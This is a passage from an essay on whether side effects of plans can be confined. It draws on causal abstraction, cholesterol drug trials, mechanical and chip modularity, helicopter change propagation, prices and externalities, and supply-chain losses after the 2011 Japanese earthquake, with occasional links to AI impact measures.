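Total cholesterol fails because interventions that produce the same total can have different effects. In the detailed model, raising only LDL to bring the total to 200 results in 120 heart attacks, while raising only HDL to reach the same total results in 60. In the coarse model, both interventions are "set the total to 200", so they get the same prediction. A prediction of 120 would be wrong for HDL, and a prediction of 90 would be wrong for both. The room averages in Simon's building work better because, after a few hours, it hardly matters which cubicle the heat started in.

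Rubenstein's definition lets the modeller choose which coarse intervention each detailed one corresponds to. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern thought this too permissive. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), they required the correspondence to follow from how the coarse variables summarise the detailed ones, so fixing LDL at 150 and HDL at 50 must count as setting total cholesterol to 200. They also required the two models to agree under every set of background conditions, because models can produce the same probabilities by coincidence. A stricter version requires the coarse model to allow every intervention on its variables, so that a modeller can't leave out the awkward ones.

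Whether an abstraction is sound still depends on the list of detailed interventions. If people could change their cholesterol only by eating more or less butter, and butter affected only LDL, then total cholesterol would be a sound abstraction. It would stop being sound once somebody invented a drug that raised HDL. An agent that finds new ways to intervene can therefore break an abstraction that had worked for everyone before it.

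Atticus Geiger and colleagues use the same test to study artificial neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). Suppose researchers think a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them. They give it 1, 2 and 3, but replace the internal activity that supposedly stores the first sum with the activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network should add 9 and 3 and output 12. An abstraction can also be approximately right, which researchers can measure by repeating the test with many pairs of inputs and counting how often the output matches the prediction. The framework covers interventions that replace a rule with a fixed value and also those that alter the rule, which are closer to what most drugs do.

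If "raise HDL" had passed the test, the planner could have told the chemists how much HDL was needed and ignored how they raised it, because every method on the list would have had the same effect on heart attacks. It failed, so the instruction needs a condition. "Raise HDL without raising aldosterone" would have excluded torcetrapib, and nearly any patient would want that limit, whatever their other goals. But nobody could have written it before learning that such molecules could raise aldosterone. "Raise HDL without changing anything else that matters" could have been written earlier, but it requires the chemists to know about the rest of the body, which the division of labour was supposed to spare them.

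Lowering LDL is a better candidate. In *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), the cardiologist Kausik Ray said that lowering LDL by five different biological pathways had reduced cardiovascular events, with a 22% reduction for each 38 mg/dL. Anacetrapib lowered cholesterol outside HDL by 17 mg/dL. If we treat that as LDL, Ray's rule predicts roughly a 10% reduction, and the trial found 9%. If lowering LDL is a sound abstraction, different methods should have the same effect per unit, as they did here. But torcetrapib also lowered LDL and patients did worse, so the rule works only for drugs that have no other large effect on the heart.

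A summary can also fail because a step's effect depends on circumstances that the summary leaves out. In November 2026, the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported that the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a), another particle that carries cholesterol, by an average of 78% in more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease. The drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events. Ray still thinks that lipoprotein(a) causes disease, because the genetic evidence supports it. He suggests that lowering it might help only people whose other risks are poorly controlled, or only after longer treatment. These are guesses made after the result, but trials could test them.

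Passing the test would still not show that side effects stay contained, because a coarse model has to be right only about the variables it includes. A model with just LDL and heart attacks could pass perfectly for a drug that prevented heart attacks but destroyed people's hearing. Task scoping has the same gap, since a planner could correctly solve its problem with a model that had no variable for the damage.

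### Can each mechanism change alone?

An intervention in a structural causal model changes one rule and leaves the others alone. Philosophers disagree about whether real causal systems permit this. In *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition* (1999), Daniel Hausman and James Woodward argued that real systems do. They call this property modularity, meaning that someone could disrupt any one mechanism without disrupting the rest.

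Their argument starts from the idea that causes can be used to change their effects. If pressing a switch causes a light to come on, then somebody could change the light by changing the switch. Pressing the switch has to leave the wiring to the light intact, or the result would not show what the switch does. So if two rules describe separate mechanisms, it should be possible to break either one without breaking the other. If that were impossible, it would be hard to see what makes them two mechanisms.

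Nancy Cartwright replied that many ordinary systems aren't like this. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), she uses the example of the carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes fuel with air. Engineers can write separate rules for how much fuel enters the chamber, how the air flows, and so on. But all these rules depend on the shape of the same chamber, so filing down the metal to alter one will alter others too. Cartwright argues that the engineers' rules correctly describe causes, even though they can't be changed one at a time.

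In an earlier example of Cartwright's, a factory uses a process that produces a useful chemical on 80% of runs, always with a pollutant as a side effect. On the other runs it produces neither. If separate mechanisms produced the two independently, each on 80% of runs, 16% of runs would give the chemical without the pollutant, but in her example none do. This contradicts the causal Markov condition, which says that once we know the direct causes of two things, neither gives further information about the other unless one influences the other. Hausman and Woodward had tried to derive that condition from modularity, so a counterexample to it also gives reason to doubt their premises.

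Defenders can answer that Cartwright's models are incomplete. If the carburettor's shape is made a variable, the rules that include it can stay fixed while the shape changes. And if one reaction makes both the chemical and the pollutant, the reaction is a hidden common cause, and someone who knows whether it took place can learn nothing more about one product from the other. Cartwright would say that the second answer assumes its conclusion, since she stipulated that the process itself is a matter of chance, with no hidden step in between. For real factories the defenders are probably right, because chemists usually find such a step.

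Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of these models, has replied differently. He treats changing one rule as a calculation, which can be useful even if no mechanic could make the change. Someone who knows the carburettor's rules can work out what would happen if the airflow were held fixed, then combine such results to predict what a new chamber would do.

These replies may well succeed in defending modularity as a principle for building causal models. They offer less support for the conjecture about plans, because a planner has to use the interventions that exist. A city that needs the chemical also gets the pollutant, and adding variables to the model doesn't change that. Torcetrapib's developers faced a similar problem. Hausman and Woodward were right about the body in this instance, since CETP and aldosterone have separate mechanisms and later molecules affected CETP without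 obviously affecting aldosterone. But the patients in ILLUMINATE took torcetrapib, which affected both.

Modularity also doesn't determine how far effects travel. In a row of dominoes, each falls by its own rule, and gluing one down doesn't change how the others respond to a push. The row is modular in the philosophers' sense, but one touch can still knock the whole row over. Ray describes effects spreading between two proteins, ANGPTL3 and ANGPTL4, which both affect a kind of cholesterol that drug companies hope to reduce. When a drug blocks either protein, the other takes over part of its work, so the benefit may be smaller than expected. Each protein can have its own rule in the model, but a planner who considers only one will still get the dose wrong.

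### How many mechanisms does a real change touch?

Bernhard Schölkopf, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proposed a more modest idea in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). Their "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that when circumstances change a little, usually only a few causal mechanisms change. Because this describes a tendency, it could be true even if some mechanisms can't change alone.

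In a standard example, altitude affects temperature, since higher places are colder. Austria and the Netherlands have very different mixes of altitudes, but the rule that links altitude to temperature is roughly the same in both. If we instead treat temperature as the cause, and write one rule for temperature and another for altitude given temperature, both rules differ between the countries. So a change looks confined to a few rules only if we have the direction of cause and effect right. Presumably we also need the right variables, which brings back the problem of who chooses them.

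Ronan Perry, Julius von Kügelgen and Schölkopf use this hypothesis in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022). Their method takes data from several environments, counts how many rules would have had to change under each possible arrangement of causes, and picks the arrangement with the fewest changes. They prove that it finds the right one with high probability if the hypothesis holds. This makes the hypothesis useful, but the method can't provide evidence that changes are sparse because it assumes they are.

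*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, provides some indirect evidence against relying on the rules that lead from causes to outcomes to stay the same across settings. If they mostly do, a forecast based only on causes should hold up well in a new place or group of people. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Forecasts that used all the available information, causal or not, were more accurate than those that used only causes, both in the original setting and in the new one.

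This doesn't refute the hypothesis. Researchers had to judge which variables were causes, and a stable mechanism could look unstable if the data left out important ones. But a planner also has incomplete data and no one to confirm which variables matter. If the stable rules exist but people with good data can't easily use them, a planner shouldn't count on them to limit side effects.

The CETP drugs fit the hypothesis only loosely. Obicetrapib and evacetrapib seem to have had few large effects besides those on blood fats, while torcetrapib also affected blood salts and blood pressure and improved the control of blood sugar. But these five drugs are not a fair sample of molecules. Developers discard most candidates long before a large trial, often because they affect too much else, so the drugs that reach patients have fewer side effects than the ones chemists first make. Developers also check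 mainly for effects on the patient. The drug diclofenac passed from treated cattle to the vultures that ate them, which a clinical trial would not have detected.

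## Microchips and helicopters: why some machines divide more cleanly than others

Unlike drug developers, who cannot redesign the body, engineers choose the parts of a machine and how they fit together, so they should have a better chance of keeping side effects inside each part. In 1989, Daniel Whitney and his colleagues at Draper Laboratory, an engineering research centre in Massachusetts, proposed a study of complicated devices such as instant cameras and the seeker heads of missiles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, told them to "get smart" and design machines the way other engineers designed computer chips.

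Whitney thought that physics ruled this out, and gave his reasons in a 1996 paper, *Why mechanical design cannot be like VLSI design*. VLSI stands for "very large-scale integration", which means putting huge numbers of electronic devices on one chip. Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, updated the argument and compared the effort that went into designing three kinds of product:

| Product | Parts | Designers | Years |
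|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | 3 million | about 300 | 3 |
| Car | about 10,000 | 750 to 1,500 | about 4 |
| Airliner | 3 million | about 5,000 | 5 |

That makes about 3,300 parts per designer per year for the chip, 120 for the airliner and two or three for the car. The comparison favors the chip because most of its parts are copies of a few designs. Whitney wanted to explain why chip designers can work with copies when car designers mostly can't.

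### Signals and power

Chip designers work in two stages. First, specialists design and test a small set of elementary devices, such as the gates that combine two signals into one. They put these in a library, along with design rules such as the minimum width of a wire. Other designers then build a processor from the library. They don't have to study the physics of each gate again, because it behaves in the processor as it did in the test.

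Whitney's explanation is that chips process signals, which takes very little power. In a 5-volt chip, a gate treats anything up to 0.5 volts as a 0 and anything above 4.5 volts as a 1, then puts out a clean signal. If interference added 0.3 volts at every step, the errors would add up to 30 volts in a chain of 100 devices that copied their input, but would never exceed 0.3 volts in a chain of gates because each gate removes the error before the next step. Engineers designed the gates to remove small errors like the ones that grew at every collision on the billiard table.

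Gates also draw almost no power from each other, so connecting one gate to another hardly changes how either behaves. But a ship's propeller resists the turbine that drives it, so engineers have to design the two together. Whitney calculates that making them as independent as two gates would require a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan. For the same reason, car makers always test transmissions under load.

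In machines that carry a lot of power, side effects can be as strong as the intended effect. At least half the power in a car leaves the engine as heat. A jet engine's rotor has to be balanced to within about 0.01%, or it will "simply explode". Whitney writes that mechanical designers often spend more time on such side effects than on the machine's main functions.

Heat and vibration also travel outside the planned connections between modules. An *interface* is the set of agreed points where modules meet, with the rules for what may pass between them. Chip designers can mostly confine interactions to the interfaces, but vibration travels through any metal that connects the parts.

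Mechanical designers also have a good reason to give one part several jobs. The case of a car's automatic transmission holds the gears in line, carries the load from the engine, keeps the oil in and muffles noise. In the lecture slides *Constraints*, Whitney (2006) imagines a modular version with a frame for the load, a plastic membrane for the oil and foam for the noise. The extra joints would take up space, add weight and sometimes fail.

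The argument is convincing for jet engines, but the amount of power can't be the whole explanation. A kettle draws two or three kilowatts from the same kind of socket as a lamp, and its designer doesn't need to know anything about the power station, because the grid can supply far more than any one kettle draws. But when millions of people boil water after a popular television programme, British grid operators have to arrange extra supply. So how cleanly a machine divides probably depends on how much power each part carries compared with the spare capacity around it. Whitney comes close to this in conceding that modular machines sometimes work, though not under severe limits on weight, space or energy.

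### Chips that run hot

If Whitney is right, chips should become harder to divide when they carry more power. This began to happen within a decade of his first paper. Manufacturers packed more devices into the same area and switched them faster, and both changes increased the heat. Apple's G5 desktop computer needed seven fans, and by January 2005 no laptop version had come to market. Intel had sold processors to computer makers as finished modules, but by then it was patenting fans and working closely with those companies on cooling. Whitney argues that these are signs that engineers can no longer design the product's parts separately.

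The power supply caused similar trouble. Mezhiba and Friedman (2004), in *Scaling Trends of On-Chip Power Distribution Noise*, report that keeping the supply steady had become a primary concern as currents on a chip passed tens of amperes. The voltage lost in a wire equals the current times the wire's resistance. In a wire with a resistance of a thousandth of an ohm, a current of 0.05 amperes loses only 0.00005 volts, but 50 amperes lose 0.05 volts, which is 5% of a one-volt supply. A busy part of the chip can therefore reduce the voltage that reaches its neighbours.

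Crowding makes side effects harder to contain. *When Everything Matters* warns that adding one more chip to a tightly packed product may block airflow to other chips, overload the power supply, or cause crosstalk, in which a signal on one wire disturbs the signal on another.

This is good evidence for Whitney's argument, since he made it before the problem became severe. Still, processors have not become like jet engines. Designers still use libraries of tested parts and give each part of a chip a power allowance. In the mid-2000s, manufacturers also largely stopped raising the speed of individual processors and put several on each chip instead, giving up some speed to keep much of the separation.

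### A seat and a sensor

Westland Helicopters, a British manufacturer, had more trouble keeping changes apart. It very rarely develops an entirely new helicopter and otherwise adapts existing designs for each customer. Claudia Eckert, John Clarkson and Winfried Zanker studied this process in *Change and customisation in complex engineering domains* (2004) and found that a change becomes a problem when it uses up a part's margin, the spare room in its weight, strength or some other property, and so forces changes elsewhere.

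One customer wanted a military version of Westland's EH101 helicopter with a troop seat inside and a large sensor outside. Eckert, Clarkson and Earl (2005), in *Predictability of Change in Engineering*, report that the fuselage could have carried either addition but not both. Suppose, for example, that the fuselage has a margin of 300 kilograms and each addition uses 200. Each would pass if checked separately, but together they exceed the margin by 100 kilograms.

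Westland had to reinforce the fuselage, which took up space inside and upset the balance of the whole helicopter. Engineers then moved other equipment to restore the balance, and each time they had to check the fit and reroute cables and pipes. The seat and sensor teams were connected only through the fuselage and overall properties such as balance. Nobody had recorded the margins in the drawings, so the company relied on designers to remember them and tell each other about changes. Earlier versions had already used up much of the spare capacity.

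This is a difficult case for any impact measure that scores actions one at a time. Installing the seat and installing the sensor would each count as a small change. The large effect comes from combining them, and from other people having used up the margins years earlier.

The researchers classify parts by how they respond to change. *Constants* stay the same. *Absorbers* take in more change than they pass on, *carriers* pass on about as much as they receive, and *multipliers* pass on more. *Classifying components based on change propagation potential* (Grinnell, Schmidt and Austin, 2012) applied the same classes to a British shopping mall. But a part's class can change. The EH101's fuselage, for example, could have absorbed the first addition and would then have multiplied the second.

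Engineers also miss connections because "most components are doing several jobs", according to a remark in *Using a crossdomain product model to support engineering change management*. At a diesel engine company, designers replaced a metal temperature sensor with a cheaper plastic one. They had forgotten that the metal also earthed a neighbouring component, and noticed only when the prototype engine failed. The new sensor could presumably measure temperature, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

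### Predicting where a change will go

Clarkson and colleagues developed a method for predicting such effects. Engineers list the direct links between parts and estimate, for each link, how likely a change is to pass along it and how much redesign it would cause. A computer then combines the direct and indirect routes. Suppose a new radar has a 50% chance of forcing a change to the frame, and a changed frame has a 60% chance of forcing a change to the tail. The radar also has a 10% chance of affecting the tail directly. If the two routes are independent, the chance that neither affects the tail is (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.63. The tail therefore has a 37% chance of needing a change, compared with 10% from the direct link alone.

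The method can find indirect effects only along links that somebody has listed, so it would not have found the earthing problem. Even a helicopter's deputy chief engineers are expected to understand only 50% to 70% of it in detail. Designers also choose how to respond to a change. Some keep it inside their own part because they are afraid to admit a mistake, and others avoid touching parts that the company has already ordered.

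Eckert and colleagues also warn that confining a change to a part that can absorb it isn't always best. The work on that part may be unpredictable, while a longer chain of changes may consist of routine jobs, so a planner who minimised the number of changed parts would sometimes pick the riskier option.

Monica Giffin and colleagues analysed the largest record of such changes, from a complex sensor system, in *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* (2009). Over eight years, engineers made about 41,500 change requests, which the researchers assigned to 46 areas of the system. The researchers traced which requests had led to others and which shared a common origin, then broke the resulting networks into patterns of one, two or three requests.

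Engineers carried out only 48.2% of the requests, and some areas stayed the same because people rejected requests to alter them. An analysis of completed changes alone would miss much of the pressure to change the design. Giffin and colleagues also scored each area from −1 for a pure absorber to +1 for a pure multiplier, so that managers could watch the multipliers more closely. Change activity came in waves and peaked late in the project, when engineers combined the subsystems and tested the whole system.

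The late peak counts against judging side effects one module at a time, because many problems appeared only once the modules were working together. But a project's change records can't show how separable its design could have been. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products* attributes the spread of changes partly to missing margins and tighter constraints, and partly to shortcomings in the tools and procedures companies use to manage changes, so better organisation might have contained some of the spread.

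### Deciding the connections first

Westland's engineers had to discover many connections after the design was finished. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, then at Harvard Business School, described a different approach in their book *Design Rules* (2000). A few designers first decide which modules the product will have, how they will connect, and how to test whether a module fits. Everyone has to follow these decisions, which are called *design rules*. All other decisions stay hidden inside a module, so its designers can change them without consulting anybody.

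Their main example is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. IBM's earlier product lines mostly couldn't run each other's programs, so a customer who outgrew a machine might have to rewrite all its software. For the new family, a small group of architects first fixed the instruction set, the list of basic commands that programs can use, and a standard connection for equipment such as printers and disk drives. Separate teams could then design computers of different speeds and prices. The same program could run on cheaper models, which carried out each instruction as a series of smaller stored steps, and on the fastest, which used dedicated circuits.

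In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas stated the matching principle for software, which he called *information hiding*. He compared two ways of dividing a program that makes an alphabetical index. The first had one module for each step, and every module depended on how the program stored its text, so changing the storage format meant changing all of them. The second put everything about the format in one module, so the others could retrieve a line of text without depending on how it was stored.

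Both versions did the same job, but the obvious division, by steps, was worse. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of System/360, initially wanted everyone working on its operating system to see everyone else's work. He later wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong.

Baldwin and Clark argue that such rules create value because a company can improve one module without redesigning the rest. Suppose a computer has ten modules and a team tries a new design for each. Each new design is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse. If the modules are independent, the company can keep the improvements and discard the failures, for an average gain of 5 points. If it has to accept or reject all ten designs together, the average gain is only about 1.2 points, because the good and bad changes mostly cancel out.

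The example leaves out the work of writing the rules and assumes that the rules keep the modules apart. But it explains why engineers would work to separate modules before they know what they will need. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin) also stresses that modular designs should be easier to adapt to demands that nobody specified in advance. The restaurant chef similarly saved pans and ingredients without knowing the next day's orders.

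### Untangling a web browser

Software has no vibrating parts and carries no mechanical load, but the early history of the web browser Mozilla suggests that dividing a program cleanly still takes effort. Low power alone may not be enough to keep parts separate.

Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin measured its structure in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). They used *propagation cost*, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. It equals the number of files that each file could affect, including itself, summed over all files and divided by the square of the number of files.

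Take a program with four files, where A depends on B, B depends on C, and D is separate. A change to A can affect only A, a change to B can affect A and B, a change to C can affect A, B and C, and a change to D can affect only D. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7, so the propagation cost is 7/16, or 44%. If a programmer rewrites B so that it no longer depends on C, the propagation cost falls to 5/16, or 31%.

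The company Netscape released Mozilla's code to the public in 1998, and its developers reorganised the program later that year to make it more modular. MacCormack and colleagues compared the versions before and after with a version of Linux, an operating system that volunteers in many places had developed together:

| Program | Propagation cost |
|---|---|
| Mozilla before the redesign | about 17% |
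| Mozilla after the redesign | about 3% |
| Linux | about 5% |

The first version of Mozilla had roughly 1,700 files, and a change to one file could affect nearly 300 on average. After the redesign, it could affect closer to 40. The comparison with Linux is hard to interpret because a browser and an operating system do different jobs. Comparing the two versions of Mozilla gives much better evidence, because the product stayed roughly the same while people changed how it was divided. Low power seems to make clean division possible, but designers still have to choose it.

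Propagation cost measures how far effects could travel through a program. It describes the program rather than a particular action, and it counts possible effects, so it isn't the impact measure that tailcalled's question was about, though it may look like one. In 35 software systems, dependencies between modules seldom caused a change to spread, and systems with more of these dependencies tended to have fewer large bursts of change. A file that only one other file uses may cause more trouble than a very stable file used by a thousand, if it breaks that one file every week. Propagation cost also leaves out effects outside the program. A programmer could delete the button that lets people export their data without affecting any other file.

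### What the separation costs

Making parts more separate has a different drawback in each of these products. For the helicopter, the main one would have been added weight. The EH101 uses the same airframe and core systems for several roles, but according to Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter*, Westland could not make it fully modular at reasonable cost. Military customers often order fewer than 30 identical subsystems, so the cost of a more general design would be spread over few sales. Each helicopter would also carry the heavier joints for its working life of about 30 years.

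Devices from a chip designer's library have fixed shapes, so a processor made from them is larger than one whose designers fit every device to the space available. The library can take hundreds of people and millions of dollars to prepare, which explains some of the difference in Whitney's comparison of design effort. IBM had a similar upfront cost before it could sell any of its new computers. It reportedly spent about $5 billion on System/360, though much of this went on factories and other things that had little to do with modularity.

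Whitney also lists less visible drawbacks. Designers may have to make a module stronger than necessary because they don't know what others will connect to it. Separation can also hide a problem until the modules are used together. These drawbacks give engineers a reason to remove the boundaries between modules whenever weight, speed or space matters more than being able to make changes easily.

*Change propagation at the interface of system and embedded software design* (2007) reports that designers of machines with built-in computers often try to absorb late changes in the software and leave the hardware alone. This makes sense when a factory has already produced the hardware, but it moves some of the burden from one module to another. The software depends on the other parts too, and the paper also reports that designers find it hard to determine the full effect of such a change.

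### Parts that serve other products

Chips provide the strongest evidence so far that the same modules can serve different goals. A designer can use the same gates in a hearing aid and in a missile. In machines, Whitney finds this kind of reuse mainly in supporting parts such as screws, valves and pipe fittings. Engineers design or adapt the parts that do the main work to suit each product. Exceptions include the Japanese car-parts maker Denso, which produces many different instrument-panel meters by combining similar parts during assembly.

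The rules for using the modules can be even more general. Keeping two wires far enough apart to prevent crosstalk is good practice in almost any circuit. This is the kind of limit that defenders of the restaurant argument hoped to find, and chip designers can follow it without knowing about the rest of the product. That is possible because specialists spent years finding out which distances were safe for a particular manufacturing process, and a new process needs new rules.

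The System/360 interface also served goals that IBM didn't share. Because the connection for disk drives was standard, other companies could build cheaper drives that worked with IBM's computers and take some of its customers. This side effect of a successful division into modules was unwelcome to IBM, but it was one of the main benefits for those customers.

The rules also don't protect anyone outside the product. A fan cools a processor by blowing its heat into the room, and the wire-spacing rule is the same whether the chip goes into a hearing aid or a missile.

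## Supply chains and cash transfers: does one plan in an economy leave others alone?

Millions of people in an economy make plans that draw on the same flour, steel and working hours, and no central designer sets the rules for how those plans fit together. Economists usually explain the fit with prices. If every scarce thing has a price, each person can plan alone, because prices reflect everyone else's plans.

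Suppose a bakery earns an extra £10 a day from its first sack of flour, £8 from the second, then £6, £4 and £2. A pizzeria earns £9, £7, £5, £3 and £1. The miller has six sacks. The six most valuable uses are worth £10, £9, £8, £7, £6 and £5, so the best division is three sacks each. If flour costs £4.50 a sack, the two businesses will arrive at this division without seeing each other's figures, because each buys another sack only if that sack would earn it more than £4.50. If damp ruins two sacks, a price of £6.50 limits each business to two, which is again the best division.

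In this respect, a price works like an interface between modules. The pizzeria's owner doesn't need to know whether flour became more expensive because of damp or because the bakery got a big order, but the pizzeria makes fewer pizzas either way. If a wedding order doubles what the bakery earns from each sack, the price that matches supply to demand rises to about £6, and the pizzeria buys two sacks instead of three. People can plan without knowing each other's plans because prices pass on the effects of those plans.

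### What the welfare theorems assume and promise

Two results, known as the welfare theorems, formalize the case for prices. The first is that when prices balance supply and demand in every market, the outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The second is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fairly equal one, if wealth is first redistributed in the right way.

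Both theorems need strong assumptions: everything people care about has a price, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and buyers know what they are buying. The second theorem also assumes, roughly, that there are no large economies of scale.

Even if all this holds, one plan can still harm another. The wedding cuts the pizzeria's daily profit on flour from £7.50 to £4, even though the division of flour is efficient before and after. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything could also be efficient.

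### Effects that bypass prices

Of the £3.50 that the pizzeria loses, £3 goes to the miller as a higher price for two sacks. The other 50p was the pizzeria's profit on the third sack, which now earns £8 at the bakery instead of £5 at the pizzeria. Other people gain more in total than the pizzeria loses.

By contrast, if smoke from the bakery's oven dirties the sheets at the laundry next door and the laundry spends £5 a day rewashing them, nobody else is £5 better off. The damage is an *externality*, an effect on others that the party causing it neither pays for nor earns from. A filter would cost only £2 a day, but the bakery has no reason to buy one, because the laundry bears the damage. Charging the bakery £5 a day for the smoke would give it a reason to buy the filter.

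Strictly, the pizzeria's loss fits the definition too, since the bakery doesn't compensate it. Economists call such effects "pecuniary" externalities and treat them separately, because what one side loses through a price, another gains. "Externality" on its own usually means an effect like the smoke.

Prices also look promising as a measure of impact that doesn't depend on the plan's goal. Flour costs the same whether the buyer is feeding a wedding or a hospital, and "pay for what you use" is a limit that suits many plans. Prices might also let us compare the broken lamp with the torn plaster in the house move, since each has a repair bill. But a price reflects what people can pay as well as what they need. If a rich family and a poor one both want the last sack of flour, the rich family can outbid the other. An impact measure based on prices would therefore give more weight to harm done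 to rich people.

### A market inside a single planner

In the comments on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, one reply to the proposal for an AI with internal prices outlined the mathematics behind it. Any problem of dividing scarce resources has a *dual*, the problem of putting a value on each resource. Under the right conditions, solving one solves the other. In the flour example, the best division of six sacks earns £45. A seventh sack would add £4 and losing the sixth would cost £5, and any price between the two produces the best division.

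The reply relied on the assumptions that people always prefer more of a good to less and that nobody's demand depends on what others have. A planner can often make the first hold, for example by treating clean air as a good instead of pollution as a bad. The second fails for fashion. In the reply's example, a rich person buys a designer handbag, and a poorer person buys one to look rich. The rich person then gives up the bag because it is no longer exclusive, the poorer person does the same, and the cycle begins again, so the price never settles.

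Two competing social networks have the opposite problem, because each becomes more useful as more people join. A high price on either one sends everybody to the other. There are two stable outcomes, and prices alone don't determine which is better.

These exceptions hardly matter while the AI is dividing iron ore and robot-hours among its own projects, but they do matter once its choices affect people who respond to each other, the people an impact measure is supposed to protect.

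The laundry example shows why pricing a harm can be harder than avoiding it. To charge the right amount for smoke, a planner has to find out how much it harms everyone downwind, but prices were attractive because they let the bakery ignore everyone else's figures. The planner also charges nothing for effects that have gone unnoticed.

### When a correct price makes things worse

A planner may also get most prices right but be unable to change one that is wrong. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one condition for an efficient outcome cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy.

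Suppose 100 commuters can travel by bus or car. A bus trip costs the bus company £3, and each commuter would pay £2 to avoid the discomfort. A car trip costs the driver £4 and costs other people £3 in delays and fumes. In total, a bus trip costs £5 and a car trip costs £7, so everyone should take the bus. But drivers don't pay for the delays and fumes unless the city charges them.

| Policy | Bus, as the commuter sees it | Car, as the commuter sees it | Choice | Total cost |
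|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare of £1 | £3 | £4 | Bus | £500 |
| Fare of £3 | £5 | £4 | Car | £700 |
| Fare of £3 and road charge of £3 | £5 | £7 | Bus | £500 |

The bus company can't find the right fare by looking only at buses, because the right fare depends on whether there is a road charge. With a road charge, the correct fare is £3, which equals the cost of the trip. Without one, raising the fare from £1 to £3 puts everybody in cars and makes the town £200 worse off.

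Local improvements may still work in most cases. The missing road charge affects the right bus fare because buses and cars are alternatives, but it barely affects the right price for a haircut. An agent that relies on prices still has to know which of a real economy's many distortions affect its task.

### How far an earthquake's losses travelled

It is hard to measure how far effects spread through an economy, because firms that trade with each other may do well or badly together for many reasons. The earthquake off north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 came closer to an experiment, because it was sudden and the damage was local. The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output, so their own slowdown would have cut national growth by about 0.1 percentage points. The actual fall was about four times as large.

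Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the losses using records from a credit agency, to which firms had reported their suppliers and customers. The records covered 750,237 firms, including 20,861 in the disaster area. The researchers counted how many trading links separated every other firm from that area. They then left out all firms based in the four prefectures and compared the rest with firms at least five links away. These are the shortfalls in sales growth over the following year, in percentage points:

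| Links from the disaster area | Customers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Two | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Four | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points more slowly than firms elsewhere, so their direct customers seem to have suffered about as much as they did. This comparison is rough because the two figures use different comparison groups. The data also leave out firms without three years of sales figures, which would include any that closed.

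The losses shrank with each link but hadn't disappeared after four, and few firms were further away. Most chains were short because the best-connected firms had thousands of suppliers, though the average firm had about five. If the distant firms used for comparison also lost sales, the true losses were larger than the table shows.

Several checks support the idea that the losses travelled along trading links. The earthquake also caused power cuts, but western Japan has a largely separate electricity grid, and the same pattern appeared among firms there. The pattern did not appear when the researchers replaced real trading links with random ones. Among firms with a single plant, which can't have had a damaged factory elsewhere, direct customers and suppliers each lost 2.3 points.

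Using a model of the economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points. In a version of the model with no trading links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the loss was 0.21 percentage points. Cutting the links would have prevented more than half of the loss, though this calculation doesn't include what firms gain from those links in ordinary years.

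All firms in the model are competitive, and everything they sell has a price. When a firm is damaged, its goods become more expensive, the firms that buy them have to raise their own prices, and those firms' customers buy elsewhere. Losses on this scale can therefore spread without any externality like the smoke.

The effect of a disaster also depends on where it strikes. Japan's Tokai region is one of the country's main manufacturing hubs. In the same model, there is a better than even chance that an earthquake there will reduce growth by 0.48 points within 30 years, and a more than 10% chance that the reduction will be as large as 2.17 points.

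### Replacing a missing part

Losses also reached North America. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2015), Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar studied the American branches of Japanese companies, which bought about 22% of their inputs from Japan, compared with 1% for other firms. When those imports fell, the branches' output fell by about the same proportion. The researchers had no monthly output figures, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a substitute. Production figures from car plants gave a similar result. Output at Japanese carmakers' North American plants was almost 60% below trend in May 2011 and close to normal by September.

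A carmaker that is missing one part can't finish the car, so it has no use for the other parts either. Suppliers that never bought anything from Japan may therefore lose orders. The American branches of Japanese firms did import less from countries other than Japan, and Boehm and colleagues presume that American suppliers were affected too.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If the price of one input doubles relative to the others, a firm with elasticity *e* multiplies its relative use of that input by 2<sup>−*e*</sup>. Boehm and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials for the Japanese branches. Carvalho and colleagues estimated 1.18 over a year and cite Peter and Ruane's estimate of at least 4.7 over seven years for Indian factories.

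| Time to adjust | Elasticity | Cut in relative use when the price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| A few months | 0.2 | 13% |
| One year | 1.18 | 56% |
| Seven years | 4.7 or more | 96% or more |

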